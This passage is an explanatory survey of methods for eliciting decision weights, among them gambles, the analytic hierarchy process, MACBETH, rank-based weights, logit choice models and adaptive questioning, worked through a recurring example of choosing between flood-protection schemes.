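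Even swaps can also work without numerical scales. In *Requirements Trade-offs Analysis by Pairwise Comparison of Alternatives and Automated Even Swaps*, Elahi and Yu adapted the method for managers at Ontario's transport ministry who were deciding whether to replace a traffic management system. The managers could not measure qualities such as security, so Elahi and Yu used swaps between steps on a scale from low to high.

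Because the process stops as soon as one option wins, it may produce only a few exchange rates. These are enough to choose a scheme or hire someone, but often too few to calculate a full set of weights to compare with someone else's.

### Questions about gambles

The questions so far are all about sure outcomes. If a flood scheme might work well or badly, the council needs a utility function, which analysts elicit by asking about gambles, or lotteries. In the basic question, which Abbas (2010) explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, the person compares a sure outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The analyst varies the probability of the best outcome until the person is indifferent, and that probability is the utility of the sure outcome.

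The answers let the analyst compare risky options. The analyst replaces each possible outcome with the gamble that is equally good, so that each option can end only in the best outcome or the worst. An option's expected utility is its total probability of ending in the best outcome, and the council should choose the option with the highest expected utility. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the analyst can ask about each one directly and doesn't need weights.

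With more outcomes, analysts usually assess one attribute at a time. Keeney and Keshavan Nair did this for nine possible nuclear power plant sites in the Pacific Northwest, in a study that appears in the volume edited by Bell and colleagues. The project team at their consulting firm answered on behalf of the power company. One attribute was how much more a site would cost per year than the cheapest one, from 0 to 40 million dollars. The team judged a sure cost of 22 million to be as good as an even chance of 0 or 40 million, so 22 million got a utility of 0.5. The gamble costs 20 million on average, so the team was willing to pay an extra 2 million a year to avoid the risk.

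Analysts can also derive weights from gambles. Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, use gambles to define swing ratings in terms of choices. In the flood example, the stakeholder would compare a sure saving of 20 million euros with a chance of protecting 800 more homes, starting from the worst scheme in both cases. If they are indifferent when the chance is 0.6, the weight on cost is 0.6 times the weight on homes.

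Troffaes and Sahlin note that such gambles are commonly criticized for involving only extremes. Their own example, about removing an invasive species from a lake or river system, used outcomes that were at their best on every attribute except one, which fell a third short. They considered these small departures from a normal state easier to compare.

The analyst can also reduce the number of gambles by settling the trade-offs first. Abbas describes a method in which the analyst builds a value function for sure outcomes and then asks only about gambles on overall value. For instance, after pricing out the flood schemes, the council would only have to consider gambles between different costs.

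### The multiplicative form

Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions under which a utility function for several attributes must be either additive (a weighted sum) or multiplicative. A person's trade-offs between two attributes, and their attitude to gambles on a single attribute, must not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Analysts can test this by repeating a question with the other attributes at different levels. The nuclear team accepted an increase in annual cost from 20 to 40 million dollars to save all the fish in a river with 100,000 salmon, and gave the same answer whether the other four attributes were at their best or their worst.

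The multiplicative form is

1 + k u(x) = [1 + k k₁u₁(x₁)] × [1 + k k₂u₂(x₂)] × … × [1 + k kₙuₙ(xₙ)].

Here uᵢ is the utility function for attribute i, scaled from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an option with attribute i at its best level and every other attribute at its worst. These constants take the place of weights but don't have to sum to 1. A separate constant, k, determines how the attributes interact. To find it, the analyst sets every attribute to its best level, where all the utilities equal 1.

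Suppose the council considers only homes and cost, with constants of 0.5 and 0.3. Then

1 + k = (1 + 0.5k)(1 + 0.3k) = 1 + 0.8k + 0.15k².

This simplifies to 0.2k = 0.15k², and the nonzero solution is k = 1.33. The utility function is 0.5 times the utility of homes, plus 0.3 times the utility of cost, plus 0.2 times the product of those two utilities.

A positive k means the objectives complement each other, so improving one is worth more when the other is already good. Cutting the cost from 30 to 10 million euros adds 0.3 to utility if the scheme protects 200 homes, but 0.5 if it protects 1,000. The council would also prefer an even chance of the best result on both attributes or the worst on both (expected utility 0.5) to an even chance of the best cost with the fewest homes protected or the worst cost with the most (expected utility 0.4). If the constants sum to more than 1, k is negative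 and the objectives partly substitute for each other. If they sum to exactly 1, k is zero and the function is additive.

The nuclear team needed only one gamble to set the scale for all six constants. They judged a site with no extra cost but the worst level of everything else to be as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best level of everything and a 0.6 chance of the worst. This made the constant for cost 0.40. The team derived the other five from trade-offs against cost. For example, they accepted a rise in annual cost from 5 to 40 million dollars to move the plant from a sparsely populated area to an uninhabited one. Since 5 million had a utility of 0.895, the constant for population was 0.895 × 0.40, or 0.358. The six constants summed to 1.15, which made k equal to −0.325.

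Keeney and Nair then varied each of the six constants as far as they could without changing their order, and the four best sites kept their places. Edwards raised a different objection when they presented the study. He accepted that experts could judge how bad it was to lose a given number of salmon, but thought the public should weigh salmon against virgin wilderness. Keeney agreed in theory, but replied that a small group of selected people makes almost all such decisions anyway.

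## What can be done with importance ratios, rankings and ranges?

Swing ratings and trade-off questions both require exact answers about stated amounts. Other methods require less precision: the stakeholder may compare objectives by importance, describe differences in words, rank the objectives, or give a range for each rating. The analyst then has to fill in what the stakeholder did not say, and in the flood example, how the analyst does so can determine which scheme ranks first.

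### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from comparisons of two objectives at a time. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, set out its mathematics. The stakeholder says which objective is more important and by how much, on a scale where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderate, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme. Even numbers are compromises between neighbouring levels. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, gives the example of a family buying a house, who are asked which of two criteria they consider more important for their overall satisfaction with it.

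Suppose the flood stakeholder answers 2 for homes against cost, 3 for homes against wetland and 2 for cost against wetland. The analyst enters these answers above the diagonal of a square table, or matrix. Each number below the diagonal is the reciprocal of the one opposite it, because if homes are twice as important as cost, cost is half as important as homes.

| | Homes | Cost | Wetland | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
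|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.817 | 0.540 |
| Cost | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| Wetland | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.163 |

The answers conflict slightly. Homes are twice as important as cost, and cost is twice as important as wetland, so homes should be four times as important as wetland, but the stakeholder said three. One compromise is to take the geometric mean of each row, here the cube root of the product of its three numbers, and divide each mean by the sum of the means.

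Saaty instead uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that the matrix only rescales. Multiplying the homes row by the three weights and adding gives 1 × 0.540 + 2 × 0.297 + 3 × 0.163 = 1.624, which is 3.009 times the weight on homes. The same calculation for the other two rows also gives 3.009 times their own weights. This common multiple is the principal eigenvalue, λmax. The eigenvector and the geometric mean always give the same weights with three attributes, but they can differ with four or more if the answers conflict. Saaty prefers the eigenvector because he thinks it better captures indirect comparisons, such as comparing homes with wetland through cost.

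The eigenvalue, λmax, also measures how much the answers conflict. It equals n, the number of attributes, when they agree perfectly, and is larger when they don't. The consistency index is (λmax − n)/(n − 1), which here is 0.0092/2 = 0.0046. To judge its size, the analyst divides it by the average index of matrices with random entries, which gives the consistency ratio. In *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies*, Hayashi (1999) averaged the index over all 4,913 possible matrices for three attributes and got 0.5245. The stakeholder's consistency ratio is therefore 0.009, far below the limit of about 0.10 above which Saaty tells analysts to have the answers revised.

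The family in Saaty's house-buying example exceeded that limit, with a consistency ratio of 0.169 for their 28 comparisons between eight criteria. Financing received the highest weight, 0.333, but the house with the worst financing ranked first overall, and the family bought it.

Saaty wrote in 1977 that improving consistency does not mean getting closer to the real-life solution. The same is true when a language model fills in the matrix.

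Scheme B scores highest with the AHP weights (0.572, against 0.554 for C and 0.545 for A), whereas A scores highest with the swing weights. Rounding alone could explain the difference. In the swing weights, homes count 1.67 times as much as cost and 2.5 times as much as wetland, and cost counts 1.5 times as much as wetland. Rounded up to whole numbers, those ratios are 2, 3 and 2. Saaty allows decimals for close comparisons, and a stakeholder who gave the exact ratios would get back the swing weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

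### What does importance refer to?

AHP asks about importance without mentioning ranges, so the objection to SMART applies to it too. Its way of scoring options partly answers that objection. Under each objective, AHP gives the options shares that sum to 1, in proportion to how good they are. If every flood scheme were about equally good on cost, the shares would be nearly equal and cost would hardly affect the ranking, however high its weight. Saaty gives the example of redness, which doesn't help in choosing between fruits that are all red.

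But the weight must still refer to an amount. Because the shares sum to 1, the weight on homes stands for the total value of what the schemes achieve on that objective, and the importance question leaves out that total too. Saaty accepts the point for objectives in the same unit. If two criteria are both in dollars, he sets their weights in proportion to the total dollars under each, since otherwise the results disagree with ordinary arithmetic. If the three flood schemes together cost 46.4 million euros to build and 11.6 million to maintain, the weights within cost must be 0.8 for building and 0.2 for maintenance. His critics want the same care for objectives in different units, where arithmetic can't be used to detect the mistake.

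Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that the critics treat weights as scaling constants, while AHP weights represent importance, which some attributes have acquired independently of any particular option. People do talk about importance this way, but the town has to decide how many homes to give up for a million euros, and this kind of importance doesn't provide that number.

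### Rank reversal

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called the rankings that AHP produces arbitrary. He traced the fault to AHP's assumption that people can weight objectives without knowing what lies below them in the hierarchy. The best-known symptom is rank reversal, which *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines as a change in the ranking after a modification that should be irrelevant, such as adding a near duplicate of an option. It dates the systematic study of rank reversal to a 1983 paper by Valerie Belton and Tony Gear.

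The flood schemes can show how this happens. Suppose the stakeholder's comparisons match the schemes' existing scores, so that B is 3.5 times as good as A on homes. An engineer then submits a second scheme identical to B.

| Scheme | Overall share, three schemes | Overall share, with a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.340 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.331 | 0.252 |
| A | 0.329 | 0.273 |

The ranking reverses, although the schemes and weights are the same. B is strong on homes, so its copy adds a lot to the total under homes and little to the totals under cost and wetland. A point on homes now counts for 34 per cent less, and a point on cost for only 11 per cent less, so the copy has in effect shifted the exchange rate in favour of cheap schemes.

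The 2004 paper *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* proposes preventing such reversals by linking the weights to how the analyst normalises the scores. Here the analyst would raise each weight in proportion to the growth of its total, giving 0.611 for homes, 0.249 for cost and 0.139 for wetland. B then ranks first again, followed by C and A.

Saaty and his colleagues have defended some reversals as reasonable, repeating an example from 1974 in which a woman choosing between two hats leans towards one of them. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of it, she buys the other hat, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Her change of mind makes sense, but it depends on a wish to be unique, which an analyst could include as an objective. But a duplicate set of drawings for scheme B changes nothing that the council cares about. Hayashi also cites the objection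 that no one has shown that the reversals AHP produces match the ones people make.

For decisions in which uniqueness doesn't matter, AHP has an "ideal mode". The analyst divides each score by the best score under that objective instead of by the total, so adding a copy of B has no effect. A new scheme that beats the old best could still change the order of the existing schemes, so Saaty and colleagues keep the original best as the reference and let new schemes score above 1. This is close to fixing the range in advance, as a value function does.

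### From words to numbers

In many applications, people choose a phrase, such as "moderate", and the software converts it to an importance ratio. One of the two objections Hayashi reports to this conversion is that the ratios spread the weights unevenly. With two objectives, going from a ratio of 1 to 2 raises the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. A "balanced" scale, which other researchers proposed in the 1990s, raises the larger weight by 0.05 at each step.

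| Judgement | Saaty's number | Balanced scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.00 |
| Between equal and moderate | 2 | 1.22 |
| Moderate | 3 | 1.50 |
| Strong | 5 | 2.33 |
| Very strong | 7 | 4.00 |
| Extreme | 9 | 9.00 |

If the flood stakeholder answered in words, the balanced scale converts the same answers into weights of 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. Scheme A then scores 0.632 and B scores 0.485, so the choice of scheme depends on the number the software assigns to "moderate".

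The other objection is that the scale stops at 9. Suppose someone considers homes very strongly more important than cost (7) and cost strongly more important than wetland (5). To be consistent, they would have to answer 35 for homes against wetland. If they answer 9 because the scale doesn't go higher, their consistency ratio is 0.20, twice the limit. Saaty would say that items so far apart don't belong in one comparison. He recommends sorting them into groups of similar items and linking the groups through a shared member.

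Saaty and colleagues also complain that people who propose new scales rarely test them, whereas Saaty tested his own on questions with known answers. In one test, comparisons of seven countries' wealth gave weights close to the countries' actual shares of national product. This is good evidence that people can express ratios on the scale when they have a fair idea of the quantities, but weaker evidence that they can do so for the importance of wetlands, which has no known true value to check against.

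Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, found a problem in the same test. The judge rated the United States against the Soviet Union at 4 and Japan against France at 3, but the resulting weights give ratios of 1.86 and 2.37, which reverses the order. Other weights would have kept every comparison in order. The consistency ratio does not detect this problem. It was 0.08 for the wealth comparisons, and only 0.03 for another set of answers that no weights could keep in order.

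Saaty and colleagues answer that weights should also reflect indirect comparisons, so the weights may have to contradict a single pair of judgements. Saaty had written in 1977 that inconsistent answers would sometimes cause this. But a stakeholder might reasonably want to be asked before their judgements are reversed.

### Comparing swings in pairs

Hayashi describes a version of the paired format in which each question compares two changes of stated size, such as protecting 800 more homes and saving 20 million euros, rather than the importance of two attributes. People compare attributes within each branch of the hierarchy and then compare a few attributes across branches, so they never have to weight a heading such as "the environment". Showing people the ranges without changing the questions isn't enough. In an experiment Hayashi cites, AHP weights looked the same whether or not people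 had seen the ranges.

His version also keeps conflicting answers instead of averaging them. If the flood stakeholder's 2, 3 and 2 had referred to swings, the homes swing would be worth 3 times the wetland swing according to the direct answer, and 4 times (2 × 2) according to the two comparisons with cost. The analyst would use the whole interval from 3 to 4 in the calculation.

A full set of paired comparisons takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 28 for eight objectives. The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei published in 2015, cuts this to 2n − 3, or 13. He later helped adapt it into the best-worst trade-off method, which uses the same comparisons and fits the weights in the same way. In the original method, people usually answer on the 1 to 9 scale instead of giving indifference points.

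With three objectives, the best-worst method asks as many questions as AHP, which is three. For answers of 2, 3 and 2, the best-worst weights are 0.535, 0.299 and 0.167, and each fitted ratio differs from the stakeholder's answer by 0.21. B again ranks first under these weights. As with AHP, it is also unclear what "important" means unless the questions describe swings.

### MACBETH

Bana e Costa and Vansnick developed MACBETH, which uses words without giving each word a fixed number. The stakeholder describes the difference in attractiveness between two options as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. To obtain weights, the analyst asks about swings. The software then uses linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of inequalities, to find numbers in which a stronger word always means a larger difference. According to Morton, the software also detects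 contradictions, such as strongly preferring a to b and b to c but only weakly preferring a to c, and suggests how to resolve them.

Suppose the stakeholder calls the homes swing an extreme improvement on the worst scheme, the cost swing a strong one and the wetland swing a moderate one. They also judge the homes swing moderately better than the cost swing and strongly better than the wetland swing, and the cost swing weakly better than the wetland swing. The swing weights fit these six judgements, because the difference in weight is 0.5 for the extreme judgement, 0.3 for the strong ones, 0.2 for the moderate ones and 0.1 for the weak one. But the AHP weights of 0.540, 0.297 and 0.163 also fit, and they lead to a different choice of scheme.

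Saaty and colleagues object to MACBETH because its solution is not unique. The flood example confirms that it isn't, but AHP produces a single answer only because it fixes "moderate" at 3 in advance. MACBETH's software also checks whether one option beats another under all the numbers consistent with the users' verbal judgments, so users can at least see how much those judgments leave undecided.

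### Weights from a ranking alone

SMARTER, the ranking-only method of Edwards and Barron, uses rank-order centroid weights. For n attributes in order of weight, the formula is

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

For three attributes, the largest weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611, the next is (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278 and the smallest is (1/3)/3 = 0.111. On a graph, the sets of weights consistent with the ranking form a triangle, and the formula gives its centre by averaging the three corners. Because each scheme's overall value is a weighted sum, its value at the centre is the average of its values at the corners.

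| Weights (homes, cost, wetland) | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.575 | 0.531 | 0.538 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.675 | 0.563 | 0.442 |
| Centroid: 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.618 |

Scheme B scores highest by a wide margin under the centroid weights, but A scores highest under the stakeholder's swing weights, even though both sets of weights rank the objectives in the same order. Under the swing weights, choosing B would lose the stakeholder only about 0.02 of overall value.

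Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, tested the formula on simulated decisions with 5 to 15 criteria and 5 to 50 options. They generated 5,000 problems of each size, drew "true" weights at random, and gave the formula only their order. It chose the best option in 81 per cent of cases on average, and one of the best two in at least 90 per cent. This is impressive for a method that needs no numbers from the stakeholder. But the simulation favoured the formula by treating all weights that fit the ranking as equally likely, since the centroid is the average of exactly those weights. If real people's weights tend to be more equal than the centroid's, as the flood stakeholder's are, the formula will do worse.

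*On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses*, a review of the field, lists more than a dozen other formulas. The simplest, rank-sum weighting, gives three objectives 3, 2 and 1 points, or weights of 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. In the flood example, A scores highest with these weights.

### Keeping every weight that fits

The analyst can keep every set of weights that fits the answers, rather than choosing one, and find out which options could still be best. An option is potentially optimal if it ranks first under at least one of these sets. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under all of them and better under some.

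If the town knows only that homes matter most, cost second and wetland least, all three schemes are potentially optimal, meaning that each is best under some weights that fit the ranking. A and B are each best at a corner of the triangle of weights that fit the ranking. C is narrowly best with weights of 0.515, 0.245 and 0.240, though not at any corner. B beats A under 69 per cent of the weights in the triangle, which helps to explain why B is best at the centroid.

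A council that had to decide now could compare the worst cases. C has the best guaranteed value, since it never falls below 0.531. B has the smallest maximum regret, which is the most a scheme could fall short of the best one. The maximum regret is 0.233 for B, 0.313 for C and 0.625 for A. In the simulations, Sarabando and Dias found that both rules picked the true best option less often than the centroid did. The rule based on guaranteed value picked it 67 per cent of the time, and the rule based on maximum regret 64 per cent.

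They had more success shortening the list of options. One rule drops an option if it could beat some other option by at most 0.10 but could lose to that same option by more than 0.10. With this tolerance, the rule usually removed over three-quarters of the options and kept the true best one in more than 90 per cent of cases for all but one size of problem. It removes none of the three flood schemes because their strengths differ too much.

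Stakeholders can narrow the possible weights by giving intervals. Troffaes and Sahlin do this with gambles in their invasive species example. They judge a one-third drop in the score for how long side effects last to be as bad as a 70 to 80 per cent chance of the same drop in the score for harm to wildlife. The weight on duration is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8 times the weight on wildlife. Each bound is a linear inequality, which computers can handle easily as long as the scores for each attribute are exact. If the scores were uncertain too, the inequalities would contain products of unknowns and be harder to solve.

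In the flood example, the stakeholder might keep homes at 100 and rate cost somewhere from 55 to 65 and wetland from 35 to 45. No ratings in those intervals put C first, so the council can drop it. B is best at the lowest ratings, 55 for cost and 35 for wetland, while A is best at the original 60 and 40. The analyst now only needs to ask whether the stakeholder would rate saving 20 million euros at least 60. If so, A is best for any wetland rating from 35 to 45.

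## Can weights be inferred from choices between whole options?

People choose between complete options every day, but they seldom rate swings or look for indifference points. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* criticizes direct rating and point allocation as unfamiliar tasks with little theory behind them. An analyst can instead show people complete options, record which ones they pick, and calculate the weights that best explain their choices.

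### What one choice reveals

Suppose the flood stakeholder picks scheme A over scheme B. If they never make mistakes, A must be worth at least as much to them as B. A scores 0.625 lower on homes, 0.700 higher on cost and 0.625 higher on wetland, so the weights must satisfy

0.700 × w(cost) + 0.625 × w(wetland) ≥ 0.625 × w(homes).

Suppose also that the analyst knows the weights on cost and wetland are in the ratio 3 to 2. If h is the weight on homes, the weight on cost is 0.6(1 − h) and the weight on wetland is 0.4(1 − h). The inequality becomes 0.67(1 − h) ≥ 0.625h, so h can be at most 0.517. Both the stakeholder's swing weight of 0.50 and a weight as low as 0.10 are within this limit.

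The limit also depends on the value functions. If the first homes protected matter more than later ones, as on the square-root curve, B's lead on homes shrinks from 0.625 to 0.435. The same choice is then consistent with any weight on homes up to 0.606.

### The logit model

Real people sometimes pick the option they value less, especially when two options are close. The logit model allows for this by giving each choice a probability:

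P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−k w·(v(A) − v(B)))).

The expression w·(v(A) − v(B)) is the difference in overall value between A and B. Under the swing weights, A leads B by 0.0225. The number k measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If k is 0, they choose at random. If k is 10, they pick A 56 per cent of the time, and if k is 100, 90 per cent.

The formula comes from random utility models, which Croissant's *mlogit* traces to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. In these models, each option's value includes a random term for whatever the analyst has not measured, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Researchers now also fit random utility models to language models' answers.

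To estimate the weights, the analyst finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that the data identify only the products of k and the weights. Doubling k and halving every weight would leave every probability unchanged. The ratios between the weights would also stay the same, so the analyst can recover the weights by scaling the coefficients to sum to 1. Coefficients of 50, 30 and 20 give weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, as do coefficients of 5, 3 and 2, with k equal to 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

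Comparing the raw coefficients of two groups can therefore mislead. If residents' coefficients are ten times as large as shopkeepers', the residents may simply have answered more consistently. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) warns that, in health research, differences in consistency can be mistaken for differences in preference. *Factors influencing oncologists' decisions for germline BRCA testing and adjuvant therapy selection* reports a choice experiment with cancer doctors and interprets only the relative sizes of its estimates and the differences between them.

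The model estimates strength of preference from how inconsistently people choose. Someone who picks A nine times out of ten probably sees a bigger gap in value between the options than someone who picks it six times out of ten, if both are equally careful. A perfectly consistent person would pick A every time, whether its value was higher by 0.02 or by 0.50, so their choices could only narrow the range of possible weights. This assumes that people make more mistakes when options are close in value, but fatigue and inattention also cause mistakes, regardless of the size of the gap.

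### When choices cannot separate the weights

An attribute that never differs between the options drops out of the formula. If both schemes in every pair destroyed the same amount of wetland, the choices would reveal the weight of homes relative to cost, but not the weight of wetland.

Pairs of schemes that differ only slightly are little better. Suppose two schemes are equally good except that one spares 2 more hectares, which adds 0.01 to its value. With k at 10, the stakeholder picks it 52.5 per cent of the time, and the analyst would need about 1,500 answers to distinguish that reliably from chance. If the schemes differed by the full 40 hectares, the stakeholder would pick the better one 88 per cent of the time, and a few dozen answers would be enough.

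Attributes that vary together cause a different problem. Suppose every extra million euros of construction also destroys 2 more hectares of wetland. Any two options then differ by the same amount on the cost score as on the wetland score, so the choices reveal only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would predict the same choices as weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The two sets would give different scores to a cheap scheme that destroyed a lot of wetland, and more choices between options like the earlier ones would not help the town decide about it.

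In records of past decisions, attributes often vary together, because better options tend to cost more. Researchers who make up the options can avoid this problem by varying the attributes independently.

### Choice experiments and conjoint analysis

In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between invented options. Market researchers use the broader term conjoint analysis for methods in which people rate, rank or choose between complete products.

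In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) used a discrete choice experiment to study what 459 Dutch adults with diabetes wanted from a glucose monitor. A literature review and interviews produced 12 attributes, which the researchers cut to seven, including monthly cost and precision. Each person made 12 choices between two imaginary devices, and after each choice said whether they would prefer the chosen device to an ordinary fingerprick test. The researchers used software and results from a 99-person pilot to combine the attribute levels so that the answers would give precise estimates.

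The researchers then fitted a mixed logit model, in which the coefficients vary from person to person. The average coefficient was 1.728 for a monthly cost of 25 euros and −1.925 for 250 euros, a gap of 3.653. The gaps for all seven attributes add up to 6.925, so the weight of cost is 3.653/6.925, or 0.53. In swing weighting, stakeholders are asked for this same quantity directly.

Twelve answers are seldom enough to estimate one person's weights, so analysts usually pool many people's answers. *Establishment of a value assessment framework for orphan drugs in China* used the choices of 69 experts to weight the criteria in a model of the value of drugs for rare diseases. Drug safety got 19 per cent of the weight among health insurance experts but only 7 per cent among health economists. Unmet need got 8 per cent and 11 per cent in the two groups, but less than 5 per cent in the pooled sample.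 This can happen when the groups prefer different levels of an attribute, because their preferences partly cancel out in the pooled coefficients, and the resulting weights may not match those of anyone in the sample.

### Do patients' ratings match their choices?

The diabetes patients also did swing weighting, which gave much more even weights. The most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the choice experiment, but only 1.4 times in swing weighting. Cost ranked first under both methods, with a weight of 0.53 in the choice experiment and 0.17 in swing weighting.

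Whichello and colleagues also calculated weights from the patients' rankings of the swings, using the rank-order centroid formula. The averages were almost as even, which they took as a sign that swing weighting flattens the weights. But with seven attributes, the formula gives each person weights ranging from 0.37 down to 0.02. The averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.18, which is possible only if people ranked the attributes in very different orders. Some of the evenness must therefore come from averaging the weights of people who disagreed or ranked carelessly.

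Disagreement explains much less in a study of lung cancer, where most patients ranked survival first. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 307 patients in Italy and Belgium completed both tasks. The Italian patients' average weights were as follows.

| Swing | Weight from choices | Weight from swing ratings |
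|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival, 10% to 40% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Risk of extreme tiredness, 60% to 10% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Complete hair loss to none | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Risk of lasting skin problems, 40% to 10% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 24-hour infusion to oral treatment | 0.05 | 0.18 |

According to the ratings, keeping one's hair is worth 42 per cent as much as raising the chance of survival from 10 to 40 per cent, but according to the choices it is worth 13 per cent as much. The Belgian results were similar, with survival at 0.59 and 0.31. The two methods agreed only moderately on how each patient ranked the attributes, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

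Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that the ratings are too even because patients could give a minor attribute 70 points without taking any from survival. When 14 of the Italian patients later divided a fixed 100 points, their weights came closer to those from the choices. But choices can exaggerate differences. A patient who finds five attributes too many to compare may look only at survival, and the model will then assign low weights to other things the patient cares about. The study had no independent measure of what the patients wanted, so it can't show which method matched those wants better. It also tested swing weighting in an online survey without a trained facilitator, although analysts designed the method to be used with one. Even so, Veldwijk and colleagues recommend choice experiments until there is better evidence.

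Swing weighting was not clearly easier for patients either. The lung cancer patients found the two tasks about equally easy. On a six-point scale, the diabetes patients rated the choice task 4.7 for ease of understanding and swing weighting 3.9. Among them, 165 people dropped out during swing weighting, compared with 101 during the choice task.

The main advantage of ratings is that they need fewer people. *A Simulation Study Comparing the Performance of Discrete Choice Experiment* (Zur, Aballea and colleagues, 2019) simulated a choice experiment and swing weighting, a rating method, for five attributes. The choice experiment, with 200 people making 18 choices each, produced scores that correlated at 0.93 with the true ones. Averaging five people's swing weights gave a correlation of 0.85, and averaging about 30 people's matched the choice experiment. The simulation assumed similar error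 in both methods. If real patients' ratings are systematically too even, averaging more of them will not correct the weights.

### UTA methods

UTA methods (from the French for "additive utilities") fit value functions as well as weights. In the original version, from 1982, a person ranks a few familiar options. A linear program then fits an additive model, with value functions made of straight segments, to reproduce the ranking with as little error as possible. Researchers in Switzerland have tried a UTA method and swing weighting with the same stakeholders.

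Many models often reproduce the ranking equally well. Robust ordinal regression, which Salvatore Greco and colleagues published in 2008, keeps all of them. It treats one option as necessarily better than another only if every compatible model ranks it higher. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to sets of weights and withhold a verdict when different weights in a set favor different options.

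In the flood example, with straight-line value functions and the 3 to 2 ratio, choosing A over B implies that the weight on homes is at most 0.517. C beats A only if that weight is above 0.521, so A is necessarily better than C, although nobody asked the stakeholder about C. The choice doesn't settle whether B is better than C, because B is better for weights above 0.514 and C is better for weights below it.

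### Choosing the next question

An analyst who can ask only a few questions should pick ones whose answers are hard to predict. After the stakeholder chooses A over B, the analyst could offer pairs of schemes that destroy the same amount of wetland, with one scheme in each pair protecting more homes but costing 5 million euros more.

| Question | Answer | Possible weights on homes |
|---|---|---|
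| A or B? | A | 0 to 0.517 |
| Pay 5 million more to protect 360 more homes? | Yes | 0.250 to 0.517 |
| Pay 5 million more to protect 200 more homes? | Yes | 0.375 to 0.517 |
| Pay 5 million more to protect 150 more homes? | Yes | 0.444 to 0.517 |

Each question cuts the remaining range roughly in half. With more unknown weights, the possible sets form a polyhedron (a many-sided solid), and each answer removes part of it. Olivier Toubia and colleagues introduced the polyhedral method in the early 2000s. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe the steps in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. The computer finds a central point in the polyhedron, draws an ellipsoid around it and finds the ellipsoid's longest axis, which is the direction of greatest uncertainty. It then designs two products, one suited to the weights at each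 end of that axis, so that the person's choice removes about half of the solid.

The method works well in practice, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the solid long and thin. Wei and colleagues instead make a round of cuts at right angles to one another, through the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the solid, and then design questions to match the cuts. For n attributes, each round takes n − 1 questions and shrinks the ball's radius to at most √(1 − 1/(n − 1)) of its previous size. Four questions are therefore guaranteed to halve the radius when there are three attributes, but the same guarantee takes 140 questions when there are 11, far more than most people would answer. In numerical tests, the new method converged about as well as the old one.

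Both versions assume that people never make mistakes. If the flood stakeholder's k is 100, they have a 13 per cent chance of answering the last question in the table wrongly. The analyst would then conclude that the weight on homes lies between 0.375 and 0.444, which excludes the true value of 0.50, and no later answer could correct the error.

Bayesian methods avoid this by giving every set of weights a probability and updating it after each answer. Suppose the weight on homes is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55. If the person picks A over B, the probability that it is 0.45 rises to 99 per cent when k is 100, but only to 64 per cent when k is 10. The next question is usually the one expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Wei and colleagues also describe a robust approach, by Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair, that allows for a limited number of wrong answers.

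Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want to predict which of two language model responses people prefer. Standard designs select the pairs whose difference in value is most uncertain, which can waste questions on pairs where one response is almost certainly better. Zhao and Jun focus on pairs where either response could still be better. Their method needed fewer answers than existing ones in tests on real and simulated preferences.

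The minimax regret approach selects questions to reduce the maximum regret of the recommended option. In the flood example, A is the best scheme for every weight on homes up to 0.517, so its maximum regret is zero after the first answer and the town could stop there. The other three questions are useful only for estimating the weights themselves, for instance to compare them with a language model's.

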